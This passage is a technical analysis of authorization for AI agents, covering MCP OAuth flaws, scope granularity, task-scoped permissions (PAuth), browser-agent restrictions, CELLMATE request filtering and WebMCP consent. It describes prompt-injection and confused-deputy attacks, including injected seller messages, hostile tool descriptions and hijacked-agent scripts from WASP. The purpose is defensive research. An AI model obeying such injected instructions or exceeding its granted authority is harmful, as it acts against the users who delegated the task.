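To arrange a return, the shop may have to book a collection with a courier. Its tool server then acts as an OAuth client and needs a separate token from the courier's authorization server. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the assistant's token to the courier.

The ban prevents several problems. A courier that accepted tokens meant for the shop would give up its own audience check. Someone with a stolen token could take it straight to the courier and avoid any limits the shop places on bookings. The courier's records might also show the wrong party as the source of a request, making incidents harder to investigate.

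A confused deputy is still possible with separate tokens. *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy, a tool server that connects many different assistants to one outside service and uses a single fixed client ID there. When the customer first approves the proxy, the outside service sets a cookie to record the approval. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy and gets the customer to open a link. Because the cookie is present, the outside service skips its approval page, and the proxy sends a code to the attacker's client, even though the customer gave the approval for a different assistant. The cookie acts as ambient authority, which this design was supposed to replace.

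The attack depends on four conditions: the proxy uses a fixed ID, it allows open registration, the outside service remembers the user's approval, and the proxy doesn't check which clients the user has approved. The outside service controls the approval cookie and may require a fixed ID, so MCP makes the proxy responsible for checking clients. The proxy must keep a list of approved clients for each user and get the user's approval for a new one before contacting the outside service.

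### What researchers found on live servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what servers did in practice, about two months before the specification's July release. The researchers found 28,715 candidates through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake.

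| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without authentication, as in the first row, is not necessarily a mistake. Most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, apparently without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The static keys in the last row authenticate the caller but give users no standard way to log in and approve a particular client.

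Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and found at least one in every server. They report 325 confirmed flaws, although their counts for each type add up to 335.

| Type of flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect address | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE, or with the "plain" mode | 81 |
| Approval page does not show the redirect address | 72 |
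| Login does not check the redirect address strictly | 28 |
| Login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the first login but not the one at the outside service | 12 |
| Server does not protect the return address it carries through the outside login | 7 |
| One-time code works more than once | 6 |
| `state` is missing or predictable | 3 |

The first and fifth rows are the registration flaws, which affected 115 of the 119 servers (96.6%). Eighty-one servers used a two-hop arrangement, passing users on to an outside service, but only 18 had a flaw specific to that step.

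The 96.6% does not describe OAuth servers in general, because of how the researchers chose the 119. They could not automate manual registration, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally. The 573 included 316 behind strict corporate access controls, which may well be better protected than the rest.

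All 119 servers in the final group therefore supported dynamic registration, the method in which the most common flaw occurs. Only 46% of the OAuth servers advertised this method, so the flaw cannot be nearly as common among them as among the 119. The study does not establish how often servers without dynamic registration have other flaws. It also missed servers that the search engines do not index, such as those on private networks.

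The study counts a missing protection as a flaw even when no account was stolen. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data. Many of the attacks require the victim to open a link and approve a login. Still, some flaws were serious enough to be listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven of the study's nine CVE entries concern registration that accepts any redirect address.

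Poor OAuth security is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, an earlier study of ordinary OAuth providers, which found that 97 out of 100 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Downgrading PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it and 68% of the MCP servers, though the two samples are too different to compare closely.

None of the nine tests covered the audience check, so the study cannot confirm or refute Dissanayaka's view that confused audiences are the most common exploit. The study also did not test the issuer check, which became mandatory for clients only in July. Replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents would close the open registration address behind the most common flaw. But servers could still fail to require PKCE or to show the customer where the authorization code is going, and the study found 153 such failures among the 119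 servers.

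## How finely each model can limit what is permitted

Even a tool server that makes all of these checks correctly enforces only the limits written into the token. Those limits can be wide or narrow, as a count for the shop's customer shows.

### The shop's account in numbers

Suppose the account holds 200 orders. The customer can view, return or cancel each one, which makes 600 possible actions. Five more actions apply to the whole account, such as changing the address or deleting the saved card, so a logged-in customer can take 605 actions in total. The task needs two of them, viewing order 1042 and returning it.

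| What the agent has | Pairs it can reach | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's session | 605 | 200 × 3 + 5 |
| Two in-page tools (view and return), with no other control of the page | 400 | 200 × 2 |
| The same two tools, plus the ability to click | 605 | The whole session again |
| A token with `orders:read` | 200 | 200 × 1 |
| A token with `orders:read` and `orders:write` | 600 | 200 × 3 |
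| Task-bound authorization | 2 | View 1042, return 1042 |

An agent confined to the two in-page tools reaches 400 pairs, while a token with both order scopes reaches 600, so OAuth is not narrower in every row. But the shop's server enforces the token's limit, whereas the 400-pair limit holds only if something else, such as a restriction in the browser, keeps the agent from clicking. The token's limit also assumes that an agent with the token cannot use the customer's browser too.

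The count treats all pairs alike, though some actions matter more to the customer than others. A token with only the `returns:create` scope from the earlier example also covers 200 pairs, but each of them is a return, and most customers would rather have an agent read 200 orders than return them all. The shop's own rules also limit what the agent can do. If only six orders are still within the return period, the server will refuse the other 194 returns whatever the token permits.

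The gap also grows with the number of orders in the account. With 2,000 orders, the same two order scopes would cover 6,000 pairs, and the task would still need only two of them.

### How a client chooses its scopes

An assistant that connects to an unfamiliar shop has to decide which scopes to request. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, it should first check the tool server's 401 response. If the response specifies a scope, such as `returns:create`, the assistant requests that scope. Otherwise, it requests every scope in the `scopes_supported` list in the server's metadata file. If the file has no such list, the assistant leaves the scope out of its request, and the authorization server determines the scope.

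The Model Context Protocol's security guidance justifies requesting every listed scope on the grounds that general-purpose clients lack enough information about a particular service to choose among its scopes. A full request seems to conflict with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority it needs, but it leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. The authorization server may issue fewer scopes than the client requested, and the tool server should accept the resulting token.

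This works only if the list is short. Under the protocol, `scopes_supported` is meant to hold the minimum for basic use, and the guidance lists publishing every scope there as a common mistake. A shop that makes this mistake and also omits the scope from its 401 response will receive a request covering all 605 pairs, and the customer then has to notice that the request is too broad.

### Step-up authorization and the growing token

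Suppose the customer first asks only where order 1042 is, and the assistant gets a token with `orders:read`. The customer then decides to return the order. The assistant calls `start_return`, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="orders:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
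  error_description="Starting a return needs write access to orders"
```

The assistant can now use step-up authorization, which means asking for further scopes after a call fails for lack of them. It adds the scope in the refusal to the scopes it requested before, sends the customer through the approval page again, and repeats the call with the new token. The new request is the union of two sets:

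```text
new request = scopes requested earlier ∪ scopes named in the refusal
```

The union rule fixes a problem that developers have run into. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test with a tool server from the software company WunderGraph and an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The client held `employees:read` and called a tool that needed `employees:write`. It requested the new scope in place of the old one, so its next token could write but no longer read. The next read failed, the client swapped the scopes back, and the browser opened approval pages in an endless loop.

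The specification at that time relied on the server to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server would then have to inspect what each client already held, and that the underlying OAuth standard uses the `scope` value for what the requested resource needs. The July specification adopted Soormally's proposal that the server name the scopes the current operation requires and the client keep track of its other scopes. The Model Context Protocol explains that this lets clients keep the permissions they need for other operations without requiring servers to store each client's scopes.

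Both reasons are sound, but the rule has a cost over a long task:

| What the customer asks for | Scope named in the refusal | Scopes in the client's request | Pairs the token reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check order 1042 | `orders:read` | `orders:read` | 200 |
| Return it | `orders:write` | `orders:read orders:write` | 600 |
| Correct the phone number for the courier | `account:write` | `orders:read orders:write account:write` | 605 |

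After three ordinary requests, the token permits as much as the browser session does. The customer approved each added scope for a particular purpose, but the step-up procedure does not remove a scope once the operation that needed it is over. A client could discard the token and request a new one with fewer scopes, but no rule requires it to.

Under the rule's literal wording, the client combines the new scope with those it previously *requested*, including any that the customer refused. A refused scope would therefore appear again on the next approval page.

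Servers can make tokens gain scopes even faster. To save approval rounds, the guidance suggests that a refusal name both the missing scope and related scopes that are commonly used with it. An IETF draft on scope aggregation responds to the same problem, that an agent can meet one 401 or 403 refusal after another in a task with many steps. Reducing these interruptions gives the agent a wider token earlier in the task.

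### The scopes that services offer

Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses, has a tool server much like the one in the example that lets an assistant check a shopper's orders and manage account preferences. The login request in Shopify's *Customer Accounts MCP server* carries a single scope, `customer-account-mcp-api:full`. The developer chooses narrower labels, such as `customer_read_orders`, in the app's configuration file, but the shopper's login request doesn't include them.

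Shopify's ordinary interface for customer accounts works the same way, and its sample request is for `customer-account-api:full`. According to Shopify's *Returns now supported in Customer Accounts API*, software can use that interface to request a return for a customer, much like the return of order 1042. Shopify does divide permissions elsewhere, and its *Access scopes* lists many pairs of separate read and write permissions, such as `read_customers` and `write_customers`.

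Google divides permissions more finely in its tool servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other office products. Its setup guide lists 29 different scopes for nine servers, and most of them separate reading from writing. An assistant with `gmail.readonly` can search the mailbox but cannot draft a reply, which requires `gmail.compose`. All three calendar scopes on the list are for reading. Google Chat has separate permissions for reading and creating messages.

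GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has coarser scopes. An older edition of GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes `repo` as full access to repositories, including private ones, and says this covers reading and writing code. The source code of GitHub's tool server, in a copy on the MCP directory Glama, lists `repo` among the scopes its tools use, along with a public-only version and three levels of access to organisations. Someone with 200 private repositories who wants an agent to fix a typo in one of them would have to approve a scope that covers all 200.

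GitHub (2026) announced in January that its server hides tools that a user's classic personal access token does not cover. Users create these tokens by hand and paste them into a program. Hiding the tools keeps the agent from making calls that would fail, but the remaining tools still work on every repository within the token's scope.

Some permissions apply only to particular objects. Google's `drive.file` covers only files that the user created or opened with the app, and GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens can be limited to chosen repositories. A similar permission at the shop would limit the agent to order 1042 but could still let it cancel the order when the customer wanted to return it.

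Clients also lag behind. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the code editor Cursor offered no way to approve further scopes during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. The person who replied had trouble finding a server to test this on, because the ones they used "just grant the same permissions as the account". That is one person's experience, but it fits Shopify's single scope. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that MCP's choice of OAuth 2.1 improved token exchange and client registration but did not change what scopes mean.

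### Why a scope leaves out the values

Better lists of scopes would help at Shopify and GitHub, but Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that such lists would not solve the main problem. Their example is the instruction to transfer $100 to Bob, which consists of an operator (the transfer) and two operands (the amount and the recipient). With an ordinary scope, the bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. The approval doesn't specify the amount or the recipient, so it also permits a transfer of $5,000 to someone else.

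They give three reasons why finer scopes cannot repair this. Operands combine, so the bank would need an unmanageable number of scopes to cover every combination of recipient, amount and account. Amounts are continuous, so the bank would have to divide them into ranges, with scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500`. Some values do not exist when the user gives permission. In "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

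The first two reasons are weaker than they look, at least for the shop. MCP allows a server to work out the required scope from a call's arguments, without publishing such scopes in advance. So the shop could refuse the call for order 1042 and name `returns:create:1042` as the missing scope. Nobody has to list all 600 possible scopes of this kind, and a token that accumulates them grows by one scope at a time. But the third reason still holds, and in practice the customer would also have to approve each scope separately.

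A spending limit does not restrict an agent to what the user permitted for a particular task either. Sharma and colleagues point out that a cap of $500 per transaction does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100. A shop can use both the cap, which is a standing rule for all tasks, and the user's permission, which applies only to this one.

### Rich Authorization Requests

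OAuth already has a way to put values into a permission. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from May 2023 with the number RFC 9396, let the client send a structured list called `authorization_details` in addition to scopes or in place of them. For the return, the list might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "order_access",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.shop.example/mcp"],
    "actions": ["view", "return"],
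    "identifier": "1042"
  }
]
```

The shop's approval page could then show a request to return order 1042, and the server could limit the agent to exactly two pairs. However, the shop and client have to agree on what `order_access` means, and a general-purpose assistant would not know the shop's vocabulary. The extension is also not among the standards that the Model Context Protocol's core authorization rules are based on.

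Sharma and colleagues object that the extension cannot represent a task made up of several calls. Each call needs its own permission with concrete values, so the user has to confirm every step. People who face many such requests tend to turn on automatic approval, which removes the protection the requests were meant to provide.

This overstates the difficulty for simple tasks. One approval can cover several entries in the list, so the customer could permit three named returns at once. The objection does apply to tasks whose later values depend on earlier results. If the customer asks the agent to return whichever of two jackets cost more, the client must look up both prices before it can fill in `identifier`. It therefore has to ask for permission twice, first to look up the prices and then to make the return.

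### Deriving the permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues propose Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), a form of task-bound authorization for these cases. The user approves the task itself, and each server works out which calls the task implies. In the main example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

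The user signs this text so that the agent cannot alter it. Software between the agent and the servers sends the signed text and descriptions of all the available tools to both banks.

Chase's server then has its own language model translate the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program. A conventional algorithm takes from it only the parts that determine Chase's own call and drops the rest. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice, looks roughly like this:

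```text
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns $1,200 in a signed envelope. An envelope is a record that ties a value to the computation that produced it, here `Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")`. The agent can pass the envelope on but cannot forge one.

Finally, the agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides 1,200 by four and compares the result with the amount in the call. It also compares the accounts. If an injected instruction has led the agent to ask for $301 or to name John as the recipient, the call does not match the slice, and Chase asks the user about that exact transfer.

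At the shop, the slice for the customer's instruction would permit `start_return("1042")`. A seller's message could still persuade the agent to call `start_return("1043")`, but the shop would stop the call and ask the customer. The slice can handle the jackets because it can describe the order number as that of the more expensive of two orders whose prices the shop itself has signed.

### How the scheme performed

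The benchmark draws on AgentDojo, an existing collection of simulated agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, and adds a new shopping set. Of its 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. Each task has adversarial calls, 634 in all, that change a sensitive value, use a tool the task does not need, or skip a condition. GPT-4.1 did the translation in all the main runs.

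| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Adversarial calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to state every value | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" means the server asked the user, who could still approve the call. The outcomes were the same inside AgentDojo and with separate tool servers exchanging envelopes over a network. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and every participating server incurs this cost.

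The upper row better reflects how people give instructions. In one original task, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The rewritten version supplies her name, her email address and both channels. The other 28 tasks that needed a question to the user also pointed to a file or web page, or left out a detail such as the time of a booking. But AgentDojo includes some of these indirect instructions to create openings for prompt injection, so the figure for everyday requests may be higher than 71%.

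An agent can avoid the question by looking up missing values and rewriting the task before the user signs it. If it takes an email address from a contacts file, it highlights the address for the user to confirm. But anyone who tampers with the file can put an address into the text that becomes the permission, and only the user can catch it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme relies on users reviewing each task carefully.

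A perfect score on 634 calls is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the server compares values exactly and the researchers chose the incorrect values used in the test. It is harder to establish whether the slice captures what the user meant. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, yet one that they print could permit the wrong refund. The user asks for a refund of the 10.00 "I just got from my friend". The slice takes the first recent payment of 10.00 to the user's account and permits a refund to its sender, without checking that the sender is the friend. A stranger who had also just paid in 10.00 could match, and the record would still carry the bank's genuine signature.

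Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to be mostly harmless, since a wrong rule would permit a wrong call only if their values happened to match. That assumes the errors are independent, but the agent and the server may use similar language models, which can misread an instruction in the same way. Sharma and colleagues also hold that nobody can inject instructions into the server's model because it has no access to outside data. But the model reads tool descriptions from every connected server, and Huang's weather example showed that a hostile server can hide instructions in a tool's description.

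The evidence also doesn't cover repeated calls, because the three kinds of adversarial call did not include a second, identical transfer. The paper's checks compare values but don't mark a permission as used. The shop would reject a second return of order 1042 anyway, but a bank would need its own protection against paying $300 twice.

To adopt this approach, a website's server would need a language model and a way to verify the other servers' signatures. It would also see the full text of the user's task, so a courier asked to book a collection, for example, would learn whatever else the customer had put in the same instruction. An organisation could instead run a trusted intermediary that checks calls and holds ordinary OAuth tokens, which requires no change at the website. The limits would then depend on the intermediary, because the website would still accept any call within the token's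 scopes.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, calls MCP's scopes coarse-grained and contrasts them with schemes that bind authority to a single operation. In one of these, SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries it out. The agent never has a token it could use for order 1043. The user still has to approve each operation, as with Rich Authorization Requests.

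Even an exact permission limits only the call, not what the call returns. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to create one cloud computer. The same request can yield a machine that can only read the task's data or one attached to an account with much wider powers. The shop could have the same problem if `start_return` returned a parcel-tracking link that logged in whoever opened it. The agent would have returned only order 1042, but the link would give it access to all 605 pairs.

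## Restricting an agent that works inside a browser session

Scopes and task-bound permissions work only if a server checks them. Many websites offer an agent only the ordinary login, which gives it a full session. At the shop, that means all 605 pairs. The user, the agent's maker or an employer can still limit what the agent reaches by choosing which logins it starts with and screening what it does during the task.

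### Choosing the agent's logins

The simplest restriction is to run the agent in a browser with no logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode in which, according to the company's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. If a seller's message had told the agent to open the customer's bank, the agent would have reached only the login page. But the agent also couldn't return order 1042 until the customer let it log in to the shop, and then it had access to the whole shop account.

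*ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, gave its closing date as 9 August and reported that its agent features would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. Users now choose a browser instead of a mode. OpenAI describes its two separate browsers in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic makes the same distinction between Claude's own browser and its Chrome extension.

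| Where the agent works | Logins at the start | How it gets more |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | None from the user's Chrome | The user signs in or imports cookies |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, on a remote computer | None from the user's devices | The user signs in through a form that hides the password from the model |
| Claude's built-in browser | None from the user's own browser | The user signs in or imports cookies |
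| The two companies' Chrome extensions | Every site where the user's Chrome profile is logged in | The user logs in to another site as usual |

The import into Claude's browser works site by site. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reports that the import excludes banking, email and single-sign-on sites by default. This is sensible because whoever controls an email account can often reset the passwords of other accounts, and one single-sign-on login gives access to many sites.

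However, a separate browser accumulates logins. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, they carry over to later tasks until they expire or the user clears them. A customer who has used it to log in to the shop, an airline and an electricity company gives the agent access to all three accounts during the next task. This resembles step-up authorization, where a token gains permissions at each step, except that each login adds access to a whole account.

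People who prefer an extension can run it in a second Chrome profile, which keeps its own cookies. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government. One reason is that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Separate cookies don't prevent the user from logging in to a bank in the agent's profile, so the user has to avoid doing that.

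A second account with fewer rights is stronger, because the website's server enforces its limits. A company might create an account for the agent in its sales software that can read customer records but not delete them. The agent's cookie then grants only those rights, whether it is used for clicks, used by in-page tools or stolen. This wouldn't work for the shop's customer, because a new account at the shop would contain none of the customer's orders, including order 1042.

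### Site lists and per-site permissions

Once the task has started, the usual restriction is a list of sites. Google's design for Chrome's built-in agent is the most elaborate. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each session, those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The model doesn't see the content of any frame from an origin outside both sets.

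Before Chrome's agent visits a new origin, a separate model decides whether the task calls for it. That model sees no untrusted web content, so a seller's message cannot reach it directly. When the agent's model writes a URL itself, a fixed rule allows only known public URLs, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker. Chrome enforces these limits, but it relies on a model to judge which origins the task calls for.

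The first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the origins where the agent could act. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described an agent confined to origins relevant to its immediate task, but did not distinguish between reading and acting. Google (2026) advises the makers of other agents that use WebMCP to restrict origins in the same way, but Chrome does not impose this restriction.

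An extension starts with much broader access. To install OpenAI's, the user may have to accept Chrome's permission to "read and change all your data on all websites". According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the agent then asks before using each new host, and the user can allow it for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. Chrome would let the extension act on any site, so these narrower limits depend on OpenAI's software.

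Anthropic's extension also lets users approve a whole site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warns that, with "always allow" switched on, Claude may take unintended actions across the website. A few kinds of action still need explicit approval, including downloading a file and entering potentially sensitive information, and Claude is not allowed to make purchases under any setting. Returning or cancelling an order is not listed among the actions that need approval or those that are prohibited. If the customer has chosen "always allow" for the shop's site, that permission covers returning order 1043 as well as order 1042.

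Employers can set lists that their staff cannot loosen:

- OpenAI's administrators can block all sites by default, add exceptions by origin, and set separate rules for uploads and downloads. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* states that a user's approval cannot override these rules.
- Anthropic's lists cover both the extension and Claude's built-in browser. A user can still open a blocked page in the built-in browser, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains that Claude's tools are disabled there.
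- Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, an undated help page, names policies that control Chrome's agent by web address, though it adds that the agent was not yet available to managed users.

In-page tools come under the same kind of permission. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before it interacts with a website, not separately for each tool the site offers. It does not support tools that come only from embedded content, a stricter rule than a site could set with `exposedTo`. Before each call, it reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. The user can turn site tools off altogether, but ChatGPT can then still use the site by clicking and typing.

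All these lists are good at keeping an agent away from the bank's site, but none can stop it from cancelling the wrong order in the shop where the customer sent it. To prevent that, the makers rely on confirmation prompts and on models that review each action. For example, Chrome's reviewing model receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, and blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. It might well block a return of order 1043, but it has to evaluate the action again each time.

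### Filtering the agent's requests

A fixed rule that limits what an agent can do within a site must be more precise than a list of origins. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a Chrome extension that checks every HTTP request from the agent's browser session against a policy for the task.

The researchers chose to restrict requests because clicks are hard to write rules for. If a rule allows the agent to click at position (246, 1023), that spot may hold a different button on another page or a smaller screen. This is the semantic gap between the rule a person wants and the events a program can observe. Blocking the agent's navigation command did not work either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

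A request carries more meaning. On GitLab, where programmers manage code, a `POST` request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a key that gives its holder access to the account. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, list such requests in a file called an agent sitemap and give each one a name. They then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition. For the shop, the result might look like this:

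| Request | Action in the sitemap | Policy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders/…` | `ViewOrder` | Allow |
| `POST /orders/…/return` | `StartReturn` | Allow if the order number is 1042 |
| `POST /orders/…/cancel` | `CancelOrder` | Deny |
| `POST /account/address` | `ChangeAddress` | Deny |

The agent could now reach 201 pairs (200 views and one return). Because the filter checks requests, an agent could no longer get around a missing tool by clicking.

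A language model reads the task and the shop's ready-made policies, picks the smallest set that is enough for the task, and fills in values such as the order number, so the customer does not have to write any policies. The model reads no web pages during this step. The customer confirms or corrects the selection, which then stays fixed until the customer changes it.

A CELLMATE policy can also limit an action to a single use, a safeguard that PAuth lacked. Without this limit, a rule that allows purchases under $50 would permit two separate $49 purchases.

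### What the tests found

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right set in at least 94% of the tasks in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks where the models also had to fill in values, Claude Opus 4.5 got everything right in 31, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 and GPT-5.1 in 27.

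The second result matters more for order 1042, since only a value distinguishes it from order 1043. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers had rewritten the tasks to name the website naturally and include realistic constraints, and everyday requests are often vaguer. CELLMATE grants no access when a request doesn't identify the site, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

The attack test used GitLab tasks from WASP, a public benchmark for prompt injection against browser agents. When the researchers repeated WASP's own attacks, fewer than 17% worked against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, so a filter tested on them would have had little to block. The researchers therefore wrote 12 scripts, one for each of the benchmark's attacker goals on GitLab, that carried out the harmful steps directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The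 goals included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and registering the attacker's key. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue or upvote it. With the policies for those tasks in force, the filter blocked all 12 scripts.

This is good evidence that the filter works even when an agent has been completely taken over, which no test of a model's resistance can show. But all 12 goals required an action that the policy prohibited. The researchers left out WASP's other site, Reddit, because attacks there mostly use permitted actions to post harmful content, such as a phishing comment. A filter that lets the agent comment on GitLab does not check the comment's content, so a hijacked agent could still put a secret in it. The agent could do the same in a message to a seller at the shop.

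The slowdown was modest. A run of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the filter, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. Producing the sitemap is more of an obstacle. The researchers wrote theirs by hand, covering 51 GitLab operations, and a large site would have to list every action that matters for security. CELLMATE doesn't protect any action the site leaves out.

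Some requests do not contain the value needed to check a policy. Amazon's request to place an order leaves out the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand and store it. The stored total can be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and immediately places the order, so the researchers slow the agent down to reduce that risk. A redesign of the page can also break the rule that locates the total. CELLMATE does not cover WebSockets, lasting connections that many sites use for live updates, often with their own message formats. More generally, Zhou and Zhang note that the precision of such filters depends on how well a policy's restrictions map to the requests and objects the filter controls.

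### A filtered session beside a scoped token

Meng and colleagues modelled their policies partly on OAuth scopes. In both cases, a developer defines the available permissions and the user approves some of them for an agent. The filter can be finer than an ordinary scope because it can depend on values and on how often the agent has acted.

The shop's own server checks a token's scope, whereas a filter checks requests before they reach the server. With a filter, the server still receives the customer's full cookie and has no access to the policy, so any request that avoids the filter has the authority of all 605 pairs. A stolen cookie used on another computer has the same authority.

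CELLMATE's protection therefore works only if no other extension interferes with its requests and the agent cannot change browser settings or use developer tools. OpenAI's extension may ask for access to Chrome's page debugger, so meeting the second condition would depend on how OpenAI restricts its own agent. Building the filter into the browser would prevent interference from other extensions, but the browser's maker would have to adopt it.

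The filter has the advantage of working on sites that have no tool server. Meng and colleagues doubted in December 2025 that websites would soon offer MCP access to their important functions, and noted that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. A sitemap takes less work for a site to provide, and outsiders can maintain one, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use. Even where a tool server exists, a filter can be more restrictive than a token. For example, a well-written filter on a shopper's browser session could allow an agent considerably less than Shopify's single full-access scope does.

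## When the user is asked for consent, and what the answer covers

Scopes, site lists and filter policies take effect only after someone has agreed to them. To return order 1042, the customer might have to agree at several points, and each answer covers something different.

| When | What the customer sees | What the answer covers | What the screen leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the shop's website | A login form | The whole account, until the session ends | Any mention of an agent |
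| Letting a browser agent use the site | The site's name | Whatever the agent's maker permits there, for one chat or permanently | Which orders and which actions |
| Confirming a single action in the browser | A description of the action | That action | Anything the description omits |
| Approving an OAuth client | The client's name, the host it returns to and the scopes | Every operation within the scopes, for as long as the grant lasts | The order number, the task and the times of access |
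| Step-up authorization | A longer list of scopes | The added scopes as well as the earlier ones | When the task will no longer need them |

In a browser session, the customer may have logged in to use the shop themselves weeks before installing an agent, so it is hard to treat the login as consent to an agent. Later requests for consent come from the agent's maker or the page, and the shop's server does not receive the answers.

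Under OAuth, the shop's own servers display the approval request and enforce the customer's answer. But the customer answers before the work starts, when nobody knows exactly which calls the agent will make. Zhou and colleagues found that many approval pages also leave out the redirect address.

The best time to ask for consent is just before a specific action, because the order number is on the screen by then. But the session cookie works whether or not the user is asked, so the user gets to confirm the action only if the page, the browser or the agent provides a confirmation step.

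### Who should ask

The WebMCP draft includes a method for putting a question to the user in the middle of a call. In the spring 2026 version from W3C's community group, a tool's `execute` function receives an object that represents the agent, in the place where the earlier example received a cancellation signal. The tool calls `requestUserInteraction()` on that object and supplies a function that displays the question:

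```js
execute: async ({ order_id }, client) => {
  const agreed = await client.requestUserInteraction(
    async () => confirm(`Return order ${order_id}?`)
  );
  if (!agreed) return "The customer declined the return.";
  // otherwise send the return request to the shop, as before
}
```

Here `confirm` opens a plain dialog with OK and Cancel buttons, and the tool waits for the answer. The shop could instead show its own panel with a photo of the item and the refund amount, details the agent may not have.

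Brosset (2026) introduced the method in February as a way for tools to have the browser obtain the user's confirmation. As specified, though, the method leaves most of this to the page. According to W3C's minutes of 14 May, Brandon Walderman explained that the page displays the question and collects the answer, and that the agent need not know about it. For example, while a tool is ordering a product, the user might fill in a checkout form, and the agent would receive only the final result.

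This relies on the page behaving well. Walderman passed on a colleague's concern that a malicious page could demand the user's attention too often. Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see such a request, but also worried about abusive sites "hammering away". The guarantee would help those sites, because the browser would have to show every request they made. An agent that can click might also press the page's OK button itself.

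The browser could ask for consent instead. At a W3C meeting in December 2025, Victor Huang described a browser permission much like the existing ones for web features, except that it would depend on which tools the site requested. The minutes record two difficulties. A site can change its tools while the page is open, so the browser has no fixed list to check. And if the browser's own dialog includes the site's text, a malicious site could use people's trust in that dialog to mislead them, for example by describing a purchase as a free gift.

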